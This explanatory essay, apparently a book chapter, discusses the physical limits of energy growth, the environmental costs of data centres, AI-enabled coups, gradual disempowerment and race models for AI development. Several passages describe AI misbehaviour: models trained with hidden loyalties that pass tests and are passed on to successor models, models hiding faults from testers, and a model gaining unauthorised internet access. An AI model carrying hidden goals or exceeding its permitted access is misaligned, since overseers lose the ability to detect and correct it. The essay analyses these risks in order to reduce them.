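warming = 288 × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1]

The number of years until power use reaches that fraction, if it grows at a yearly rate g, is:

years = ln(6,000q) ÷ ln(1 + g)

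The 6,000 is 120,000 divided by 20. The table applies both formulas to power use that doubles every year and to power use that grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or nearly tenfold each century.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power use (terawatts) | Warming | Years if power use doubles annually | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 0.7°C | 5.9 | 180 |
| 8.6% | 10,300 | 6°C | 9.0 | 275 |
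| 18% | 21,300 | 12°C | 10.1 | 307 |
| 72% | 86,900 | 42°C | 12.1 | 368 |
| 100% | 120,000 | 54°C | 12.6 | 383 |

With annual doubling, Earth would take about six years to go from slight warming to a level of heat at which it could lose its oceans. Greater efficiency would delay this only a little. If machines produced a tenth as much waste heat for the same work, each date would come 3.3 years later in the fast case and about a century later in the slow one. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* projects tenfold growth in power use per century for 400 years and concludes that the surface would reach the boiling point of water. The formula gives about 95°C for the same power use, which roughly agrees.

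The model is very simple, and its errors go in both directions. It leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would amplify the warming, so Balbi and Lingam regard its results as underestimates. The table gives 0.7°C of warming for waste heat of 1 per cent, which is about 2.4 watts per square metre. Greenhouse heating of only slightly more than that has already warmed Earth by more than 0.7°C. But the table gives the temperatures Earth would eventually reach if power use stopped growing. The oceans warm slowly, so in the fast case actual temperatures would lag behind. The table is therefore a better guide to how much power use Earth could tolerate than to the temperature in any particular year.

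Solar power adds less heat, because Earth would absorb most of that sunlight anyway. Panels warm the planet only if they are darker than the ground or water they cover. According to Balbi and Lingam's equations, perfectly black panels would add heat equal to about 30 per cent of the power they collected. Covering the whole planet with them would warm it by about 27°C.

Solar-powered growth would destroy wild habitats long before it overheated the planet. A panel that converts a fifth of the light falling on it produces about 36 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying the world's present 20 terawatts would take about 560,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of France, and supplying 1,200 terawatts would take about 33 million square kilometres, more than a fifth of all land.

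### Whether industry could double every year

World energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the industrial revolution. The argument that it could instead double every year is that human labour now limits how fast an economy can grow, and it takes about two decades to raise and educate a worker. If robots could do all the work of mining, construction and manufacturing, they could build more robots and the factories to make them. Industry would then grow as fast as it could copy itself, so if copying the mines, factories and power stations took a year, power use would double every year.

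Living things show that physics allows fast copying. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in a few days using sunlight, water and dissolved minerals. An industry that copied itself would have to make more complicated things, such as computer chips. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce the energy used to make it, and a solar-powered industry would have to build everything else it needed as well as the panels. Doubling every year would need better technology than people have now, which a superintelligence might well provide.

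Yudkowsky and Soares imagine much faster growth in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in The Spectator, solar cells in their story darken the sky until crops fail, and tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. If the first generator produced one kilowatt, its descendants would match all the sunlight Earth absorbs within 47 hours, if they never ran short of materials. Bringing the whole ocean to the boil at that power would still take more than a century, so the generators would have to keep copying themselves well past that point, and everyone would be dead long before the ocean boiled. Nobody has built anything like these generators, and the story assumes that a superintelligence could design them without long experiments.

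Present AI companies are a mixed precedent for how fast a fully automated industry could grow. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy policy, tracks 93 data centres built for AI. Their estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, doubling about every seven months, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. But these companies relied on chip factories and power equipment that the rest of the economy had built, and they are now running short of both. The IEA expects the shortages to last for years. A fully automated industry would have to overcome each such shortage itself, and could grow only as fast as it could copy its slowest part to reproduce.

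### Moving industry off the planet

Machines in orbit or on the Moon could release their heat straight into space. Balbi and Lingam describe this as one way a civilisation could keep expanding without making its home planet uninhabitable. It would not help if people beamed the power back to Earth, because it would turn into heat here. A giant sunshade could cancel that heat by blocking an equal amount of sunlight, but it would leave less light for plants and solar panels.

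Expanding into space would also delay the limit on growth by much less than the size of space suggests. Starting from 20 terawatts of power use, growth of 2.3 per cent a year would use all the Sun's light in about 1,350 years, and annual doubling would do so in 44. Exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely anywhere, so an expanding industry would eventually have to slow down. The effect on life on Earth depends on whether industry slows down or moves into space before it does too much damage here.

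Industry might be able to leave Earth early. If machines can build an industry that copies itself, they could send a small one to the Moon and let it grow there, with little extra heat or mining on Earth. But building on Earth would probably be faster at first, because the mines, ports and power stations are already here, and a company or machine trying to stay ahead of a rival might not wait for industry on the Moon to grow.

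Energy use could also grow slowly or stop growing. Balbi and Lingam cite a study of ten imagined versions of Earth's technology 1,000 years from now. In five of them, energy use has stopped growing. In another, AI systems expand into space while increasing their energy use by 1 per cent a year.

### What data centres do now

Present data centres harm the environment mainly through the fuel burned to produce their electricity and the water and land they take from other uses. Their waste heat matters little. Data centres use nearly 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 1.7 per cent of the world total, according to topontiki.gr's *ΙΕΑ* (2026), a Greek news report on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. That is an average of 57 gigawatts, or about one two-millionth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

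Data centres' demand for electricity is growing fast. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that it rose by 17 per cent that year, compared with 3 per cent for electricity use in general. Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in American electricity use, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Demand from centres focused on AI rose by 50 per cent, Enlit reports, even though the energy needed for each AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. Efficiency has not reduced the total so far because more people are using AI and giving it harder tasks.

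Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70 per cent, each unit of electricity will produce about 15 per cent less carbon dioxide than now. According to Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent*, by 2030 coal could supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres and gas about 60 per cent for American ones, while renewables could supply around 70 per cent in Europe.

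Coal and gas now generate about 60 per cent of the electricity that data centres use. At roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, data centres' total electricity use produces about 200 million tonnes a year, around half a per cent of the roughly 38 billion tonnes that the world emits from energy and industry.

Data centres also accounted for 885 billion litres of water use in 2025, according to the IEA. The centres themselves used 240 billion litres, or half a cup a day for each internet user. Most of the rest went into generating electricity and making chips. Farms use far more, but a river basin can still run short. About 30 per cent of existing and planned data centre capacity is in places where water supplies are already strained.

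Governments have begun to halt data centre projects. Thailand froze 49 data centres under construction and 117 awaiting approval while officials worked out rules on water and location, topontiki.gr reports. American states and towns imposed 245 temporary halts between January and July 2026, compared with about 50 in all of 2025, for reasons that included water, electricity prices and land use. People can evidently still stop machines from taking resources when the data centres are in their own district and need a permit.

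### What AI could do for the climate and wildlife

AI could also reduce emissions, perhaps by much more than it adds. In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI tools, such as those that save fuel in factories, could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions. That is about seven times what data centres emit now. The estimate does not include new inventions, such as better batteries or cheaper steelmaking without coal.

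The estimate depends on companies choosing to use the tools. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA found the energy sector is struggling to adopt them, while technology companies invest billions in data centres. A factory that saves money on fuel may also spend the savings on making more goods. The same AI can help oil companies find and extract oil more cheaply, which would raise emissions. However, technology companies are now the biggest buyers of renewable energy, and their orders could help make clean power cheaper for everyone else.

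Larger benefits might come from changes in farming. Farms occupy about 48 million square kilometres, nearly a third of all land. About four-fifths of that is pasture or grows animal feed, yet meat, milk and eggs supply less than a fifth of humanity's calories. AI might help people invent substitutes that are as cheap and tasty as the originals. If these replaced half of all animal products and land use fell in proportion, about 19 million square kilometres would become available, almost twice the area of Canada. This is over 30 times the area of solar panels needed to supply the world's present power use.

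Much of the freed land would be too dry for trees, but forest might return to a quarter of it. If each hectare then absorbed five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a plausible figure for young forest, the new trees would take up about 2.4 billion tonnes annually until they matured. Wild animals would also gain habitat. But landowners might prefer to build on the land. If power use doubled every year and came from solar panels, the panels would cover all 19 million square kilometres of freed land in about five years.

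Cheap energy could also undo some past damage. Present machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air need roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Removing a trillion tonnes, more than a third of what people have emitted since 1850, would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 11 years. A world that used ten times as much energy could do it in 11 years with a tenth of its supply. Removing that much carbon dioxide might lower the global temperature by nearly half a degree, while the waste heat from the higher energy use would raise it by about 0.1°C in Balbi and Lingam's model. Using much more energy than people do today could therefore be good for the climate, as long as growth stopped far below the levels in the table.

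### Whether promised benefits justify present costs

In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued for committing fully to AI data centres on the grounds that the world was never going to meet its climate goals anyway. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, calls this kind of gamble unacceptable. The damage from emissions is known, it argues, while the benefits depend on a machine that nobody knows how to build and that might arrive too late to help. Climate change is also hard to solve because doing so requires huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests. A superintelligence would have to find a solution that worked and that people found morally tolerable, and there may not be one.

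The gamble looks better than the chapter suggests if we count only carbon. If data-centre emissions rise steadily from 200 million tonnes a year to 340 million in 2030, they will total about 1.4 billion tonnes over five years. Even if AI is responsible for all of that, a 4 per cent chance of ending the world's emissions one year sooner would make up for it. The chapter warns that the attempt could itself lead to human extinction through climate change, but these emissions are far too small to make that likely. The chapter also relies partly on weaknesses researchers found in AI systems between 2020 and 2024, some of which newer systems have overcome.

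Environmental problems that require cooperation would be harder for a superintelligence to solve. The world already has solar panels and wind turbines, and it could install them much faster if governments agreed to. A superintelligence cannot make a coal-producing region vote to close its mines merely by having a better plan. It could help most by making clean technology so cheap that people chose it for their own benefit and did not need to cooperate. Engineers have already made solar power this cheap in many places without superintelligence.

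The calculation also leaves out who is harmed and who benefits. A family living beside a gas-fired power station breathes its fumes now, but the people who gain from a later invention may live elsewhere or not yet exist. A company that thinks the gamble is worth taking could mostly answer this objection by paying for clean power and building where water is plentiful. This might delay its plans by a year or two, a much smaller loss than giving up the hoped-for benefits.

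### What would decide the result

The future of the natural world depends partly on whether whoever holds power values nature for its own sake or only for what it provides. People now need insects to pollinate crops and forests to protect their water supply. If machines could make food and clean water without them, people could return land to wildlife, but they would also have less practical reason to protect nature. A machine whose only goal was human welfare might keep people healthy in sealed cities on an otherwise lifeless planet. One whose goals included the welfare of every animal that can suffer might redesign wild nature, as Soares thinks people might.

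Even people who cared greatly about nature would need a limit on power use that everyone had to obey, though it could be generous. If humanity kept its power use on Earth to 200 terawatts, ten times the present level, each of ten billion people could have 20 kilowatts, about twice what an average American uses today. Land use would also need a limit, since solar panels alone would need 5.6 million square kilometres to supply that much power. People could live very well within these limits, so the pressure to break them would come mainly from those who wanted more computers or a larger army than their rivals. Shortages of transformers and chips slow such people down today, but an automated industry could end those shortages, and a law would then have to restrain them instead.

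Some of the damage would be reversible. Waste heat stops building up when the machines producing it stop. The land would then cool within years, though the deep ocean would take centuries. Carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer, but machines could remove it. Water lost to space and species that died out before anyone had collected their cells would not come back. Scientists might one day recreate chimpanzees from frozen tissue, but those animals would have no mothers to show them how to crack nuts or fish for termites.

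## Who would hold power if the machines obey

A legal limit on armies or computers restrains the strongest party only if someone else can enforce it. Even dictators have so far depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to help them, but obedient machines could end that dependence. Alignment makes a machine pursue its makers' aims but doesn't determine who those makers are or whom they care about, so a well-aligned machine could run hospitals for a health minister or a secret police force for a tyrant.

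Humanity could solve alignment and still end up in a world where a few people are in control and most live badly. A small group might seize power, or institutions might gradually stop needing the public and so stop serving it.

### Coups without soldiers who can refuse

In March 1920, troops opposed to Germany's new republic occupied Berlin and declared an official named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled, but senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the city's water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days.

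In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They have in mind systems that outdo the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power and keep it needs soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse to help, reveal the plan or demand something in return.
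3. AI systems and robots become able to do their work.
4. Whoever controls the machines can make them loyal to one person or a small group.
5. That group can then take power with hardly anyone else's cooperation.

A president could openly replace officers with AI systems that answer only to him, and justify the change as a way to make the army faster. An executive at an AI company could train a model to serve him and to hide this until ministries and armed forces relied on it. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass on its loyalty to him. The company's leaders might not even need a model with hidden loyalties, because they could use a far more capable model before anyone outside had access to it. Millions of copies could then look for weaknesses in a country's defences while its government still relied on human analysts.

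The third step is the furthest from present reality, since armies still consist mainly of people. But plotters have rarely needed a whole army. A few units can be enough if the rest expect the coup to succeed and stay in their barracks, so a small robot force might be enough too. There is some evidence that secret loyalties are possible. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a question contained a particular reminder. An executive who deliberately hid a loyalty in a model could also check whether the company's own tests detected it before releasing the model.

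Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that outside experts inspect them for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most capable systems, and armed forces to buy from more than one supplier. Using more suppliers, however, raises the chance that at least one sells systems with a secret loyalty. If each of three suppliers had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 14 per cent, though the chance that all three did would be one in 8,000. Buying from three suppliers is safer than buying from one only if systems from two of them could stop a coup by systems from the third.

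These safeguards also require machines that sometimes disobey. A military system that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what the law is, which would be hardest after a disputed election, when two people claimed to be president. A leader who controlled parliament could also change the law to make an order lawful before giving it. Human soldiers sometimes refuse even lawful orders because of their conscience. A machine that could do the same would protect better against tyrants, but it would be harder to correct if its moral judgment was faulty.

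### When institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and nobody has to plan it. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people's interests reasonably well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
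3. AI replaces much of that work and thought.
4. The institutions then have less reason to serve people, who also find it harder to influence them.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely, until people can no longer reverse the process.

A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing workers has a financial reason to keep them healthy and educated, whatever ministers think of them. Suppose AI companies came to pay 90 per cent of taxes, and a minister had enough money for either a hospital or a power station for data centres. Neglecting the data centres would lose more revenue, so she might build the power station even if she felt sorry for the patients. The companies could also spend some of their profits on political campaigns, and AI systems could produce most of the news that voters saw about the choice.

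This could lead to a state that AI runs effectively but without democratic participation, which Jedlička (2026) describes in *Why do we need social singularity*. Every machine in such a state might do exactly what its owner asked. A tax office's systems would collect taxes and a newspaper's would attract readers, but no system would be assigned to make sure that people still had a say in the result.

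The second step is hard to test, because every large society so far has needed most of its people. History gives it some support. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30 in early 1918, when it needed millions of soldiers and factory workers for the war. But campaigners had demanded wider voting rights for decades before the war, so military need was at most part of the reason.

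### What happens in states that live from oil

Governments with large oil revenues offer a partial test, since they can pay their bills without taxing many workers. Equatorial Guinea began producing oil on a large scale in the 1990s, and within about fifteen years its average income was among the highest in Africa. Yet a 2006 survey found that roughly three-quarters of the population lived below the national poverty line. The president, Teodoro Obiang, had seized power in 1979 and stayed in office throughout.

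Norway, by contrast, has saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund worth about two trillion dollars, or roughly $350,000 for each resident. It was already a stable democracy with strong trade unions when companies found oil there in 1969, so voters could insist on a share. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs but much less political power than Norwegians have, and their many foreign workers have even fewer rights. Oil money can thus lead to poverty under a dictator, comfort without much political power, or comfort with it. The outcome seems to depend largely on the institutions that existed before the money arrived.

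The comparison with oil states may understate the danger of AI. Oil states still need engineers, soldiers and police officers, and a dissatisfied citizen can sometimes move to a country that needs her work. If machines replaced workers everywhere, her labour would give her no influence in any country. The comparison may also overstate the danger, because AI might make goods such as medicines and houses cheaper, which oil does not, and so let a ruler keep everyone comfortable for a tiny part of the national income. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil causes dictatorship, since many oil states were dictatorships before they had oil.

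### Growing richer while losing ground

Whether most people gain financially depends on how fast total income grows compared with how far their share of it falls. Suppose a country's total income is 100. The richest tenth receives 40, of which 30 comes from property and 10 from work. Everyone else receives 60, of which 5 comes from property and 55 from work. Machines then take over all paid work, and total income rises to 1,000.

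If prices stay the same, the majority needs only 6 per cent of the new total to match its old income. But the machines might compete with people for land and energy. If people used to spend 30 per cent of their income on housing and energy, and these became ten times as expensive while other prices stayed the same, their old purchases would cost (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 1) = 3.7 times as much. In general:

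break-even share = old share × rise in the cost of old purchases ÷ rise in total income

With higher housing and energy prices, the break-even share is 60 per cent × 3.7 ÷ 10, or about 22 per cent.

| Majority's share of total income | Its income | Purchasing power if prices stay the same | Purchasing power if housing and energy cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 10 times the old level | 2.7 times |
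| 30% | 300 | 5 times | 1.4 times |
| 14.3% | 143 | 2.4 times | 0.64 times |
| 6% | 60 | the same | 0.27 times |
| 3% | 30 | half | 0.14 times |

The row for 14.3 per cent shows what would happen if wages disappeared, each group kept its old share of property and the government did nothing. The majority owned a seventh of the property (5 out of 35), so it would receive a seventh of the new income. At the old prices it would be more than twice as rich as before, but with more expensive housing and energy it could no longer afford its old way of life. These figures are averages, and anyone who owned nothing would receive nothing.

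A tax of just over 9 per cent on the income of the richest tenth, paid to everyone else, would be enough to let the majority afford its old purchases again. The richest tenth would still have about 19 times its old income. The harder problem is whether the majority could make the rich pay. Before the change, the average person in the richest tenth received six times as much as the average person outside it. Without the tax, the ratio would rise to 54 to one. If money buys political influence, the majority could lose a great deal of that influence even if prices had not changed and their own incomes had more than doubled.

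### Whether advisers and voters could correct the drift

The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people own property, so the machines' earnings would go to them. AI could also invest the money on their behalf. This argument doesn't depend on comparative advantage, because owners can receive income without selling their work. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent.

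Davidson makes similar points about culture and the state. Machines might produce most films and news, but people with money would decide what succeeded. Politicians and company heads could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. He finds it hard to see why these leaders would then let it happen, especially since they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if people solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

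This is a good reply to the claim that *everyone* would lose power. It is much less comforting for people who own little, and Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people own the relevant property. He finds it more convincing that markets and competition would disempower most people while those who owned property and controlled the AI systems kept their power. The result would be much the same as after a coup, without anyone having to plan it.

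Property also protects people only while courts and police defend it. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot replace them. If taxes on AI paid for everyone's food, people would depend on the government more than most workers do now.

Truthful advisers would help voters most where elections still worked. An adviser could tell the majority in the example that a 9 per cent tax would restore its standard of living, and the majority could vote for it. But the advice would not enable voters to make the army or the AI companies accept the result. Some people would also have better advisers than others. A tenant with one cheap AI lawyer might face a property company that could pay for 10,000 copies of a better one. And people might not want the truth. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the view he criticises, imagines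 customers who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and who adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control.

Even people in charge might find that the machines serve their office rather than them. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he does not decide how the government spends it. If a government's AI systems handled every stage of a decision, a minister might have nothing left to do but sign. The monarchy's history partly supports Davidson, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament had him executed in 1649. Powerful people will probably resist as they lose control, although they may start too late.

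Jedlička thinks ordinary people would resist too. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that worsens the danger, in a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure, even if the bank was sound. Jedlička therefore distinguishes a technological singularity from a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect the technological one.

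That makes a smooth decline less likely, but expectations can also make things worse. Jedlička notes that the Manhattan Project's success in building the first atomic bombs led governments to spend heavily on other research with military uses. Governments that expected superintelligence could likewise give the armed forces more control over AI.

Protest also works best while people's work is still needed. The strike against Kapp succeeded because Berlin could not function without its workers, and a strike by people already replaced by machines would stop nothing. This weakens another of Davidson's suggestions, that a gradual process gives people time to respond, so society can leave much of the problem until it becomes clearer. By the time everyone could see the danger, most people might have lost their main means of responding.

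### Shared ownership, legal limits and Wang's warning

One remedy is to give everyone a share of the machines before wages disappear. A government could acquire shares in AI companies, put them in a public fund and pay every citizen an equal dividend. If such a fund owned a tenth of all property in the example, the majority would receive about 219 in total, almost the 222 it needs to buy what it bought before. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil revenue since 1982. But in 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut that year's payment roughly in half. Citizens who relied on such a fund for all their income would need much firmer legal protection, and some way to make the government respect it.

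Other proposals would limit what governments may do with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei supports using AI to defend democracies but would forbid democratic governments to use it for mass surveillance of their own citizens or mass propaganda. He worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. Laws against this would work best if several independent bodies had to approve the use of force and could switch the drones off, because the leader a law is meant to restrain may also be the one who enforces it.

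Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists power-sharing agreements as one possible solution. It also warns that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence can help with them. Such agreements would probably be easier to make early. Two groups that each had an even chance of getting everything might both prefer a guaranteed half, since the second half of a vast fortune is usually worth less to its owner than the first. Once one group had won, it would have little reason to offer the other anything.

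A bill in the US Congress would keep anyone from controlling a superintelligence by banning superintelligence altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to Common Dreams. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place and create a government agency to oversee the technology.

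Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, posted a warning on X on 22 November, as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports. He wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." In the post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. He also criticised as "lazy" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wanted technology that would give all humans more power over their lives, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to change course.

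Wang was reacting partly to a mathematician's claim to have proved, with help from Anthropic's Claude, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified. Even a correct proof would have little bearing on who ought to control AI.

Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but complained that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated an agreement with China. In a second post the next day, Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to make it safer. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for making AI improve itself.

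The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, denies that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger lies in the people who control the software. Wang's warning about handing society over to AI does not cover this danger, since Meta's executives could keep a superintelligence completely obedient and use it to take control of society themselves. Wang wants all humans to have more power, which would rule this out, but he did not suggest how anyone outside Meta could hold the company to that goal.

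## Pace, rivalry and the chance to correct mistakes

Companies can change course, as Wang wants them to, only if they notice a mistake while they can still correct it. They might build new systems faster than anyone can find the faults in the old ones, or see a warning and ignore it. They might also want to stop but be unable to, because the system resisted or their rivals would carry on.

The Boeing 737 Max shows how competition can lead people to rush and then ignore a warning, even in a heavily regulated industry. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In October 2018, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to a crash that killed 189 people. American regulators soon estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's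 lifetime, but they let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Another crash killed 157 people the following March. Governments then grounded every 737 Max, and the United States kept them grounded for 20 months. Governments could ground the planes because there were only a few hundred and airlines had others to use.

### Fast and slow takeoff

A slower takeoff would give people more chances to test a system, learn from the results and undo a mistake. Suppose each round of testing a model, finding a fault and retraining takes three months. A ten-year takeoff would allow 40 rounds and a one-year takeoff would allow four, but a one-month takeoff would end before the first round was finished. If each round removed a quarter of the remaining faults, about 32 per cent would be left after one year and practically none after ten. In reality, new models would bring new faults, and testers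 might never find a fault that a model was hiding.

Speed matters even more if a company uses each model to help build the next. Suppose a fault takes four months to find. If a new model appears once a year, people find the fault before the faulty model has a successor. If one appears every month, the faulty model has four successors by then, any of which may have inherited the fault.

A slow takeoff has drawbacks too. It gives rivals time to catch up, so more companies could have dangerous systems at once. It also gives hospitals and banks time to become dependent on AI, and switching off a faulty system would then do more harm.

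Laws usually take longer to change than software. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. In four years, or two terms of the US House of Representatives, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the AI companies could take far longer to change daily life. The delay would give workers and officials time to adapt, but voters might see little reason to act until the systems in the laboratories were already far advanced.

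### A model of the race

Even companies that want more time may not take it if they are afraid of losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

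A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its level to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which loses it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut therefore pays. The other team does the same, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a level of 0.5. With n teams, the general result is:

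s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50 per cent. Each can therefore expect a payoff of only 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution.

Teams behave differently if they know more. When each knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risks. When all of them know one another's, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

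| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Greater enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of capability set at µ = 4 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk. The risk is lowest when no team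 knows even its own capability, although when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

The model's percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that enmity is the same between every pair of teams and that each team sets its safety level only once, so no team can slow down after seeing a warning. The payoffs also exclude everyone outside the teams, who would suffer in a disaster without having had any say. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, readers suggest adding a government regulator and note that some safety work also makes a product more useful. For example, a company that sells an assistant to banks loses customers if the assistant leaks their passwords. But customers may not pay for precautions against a danger that appears only in much more capable systems. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe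 and Flynn, 2018) adds that a race could make developers less willing to accept delays while they install and test controls, or to use controls that make a system slower or less capable.

### Pauses and restarts in 2026

Unlike the teams in the model, developers in 2026 had warnings and could respond to them. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI systems. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the industry had a gas pedal but no brake, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, and it warned that rivals would race ahead if it did, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

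After the attack on Hugging Face in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but the letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified capability level. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's head of research, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). Altman did not sign, though he said the industry might have to slow down in a way that did not feel like collusion among the companies.

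OpenAI paused testing while it improved the isolation of its models, and in August it paused part of its training for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* says it restarted its largest planned training run of that kind on 28 August. In September, after a model got unauthorised access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost".

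Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed a more lasting slowdown in three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check compliance.

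Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. They could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, which rivals would need to know before they slowed down too.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. More than 100 employees were moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead.

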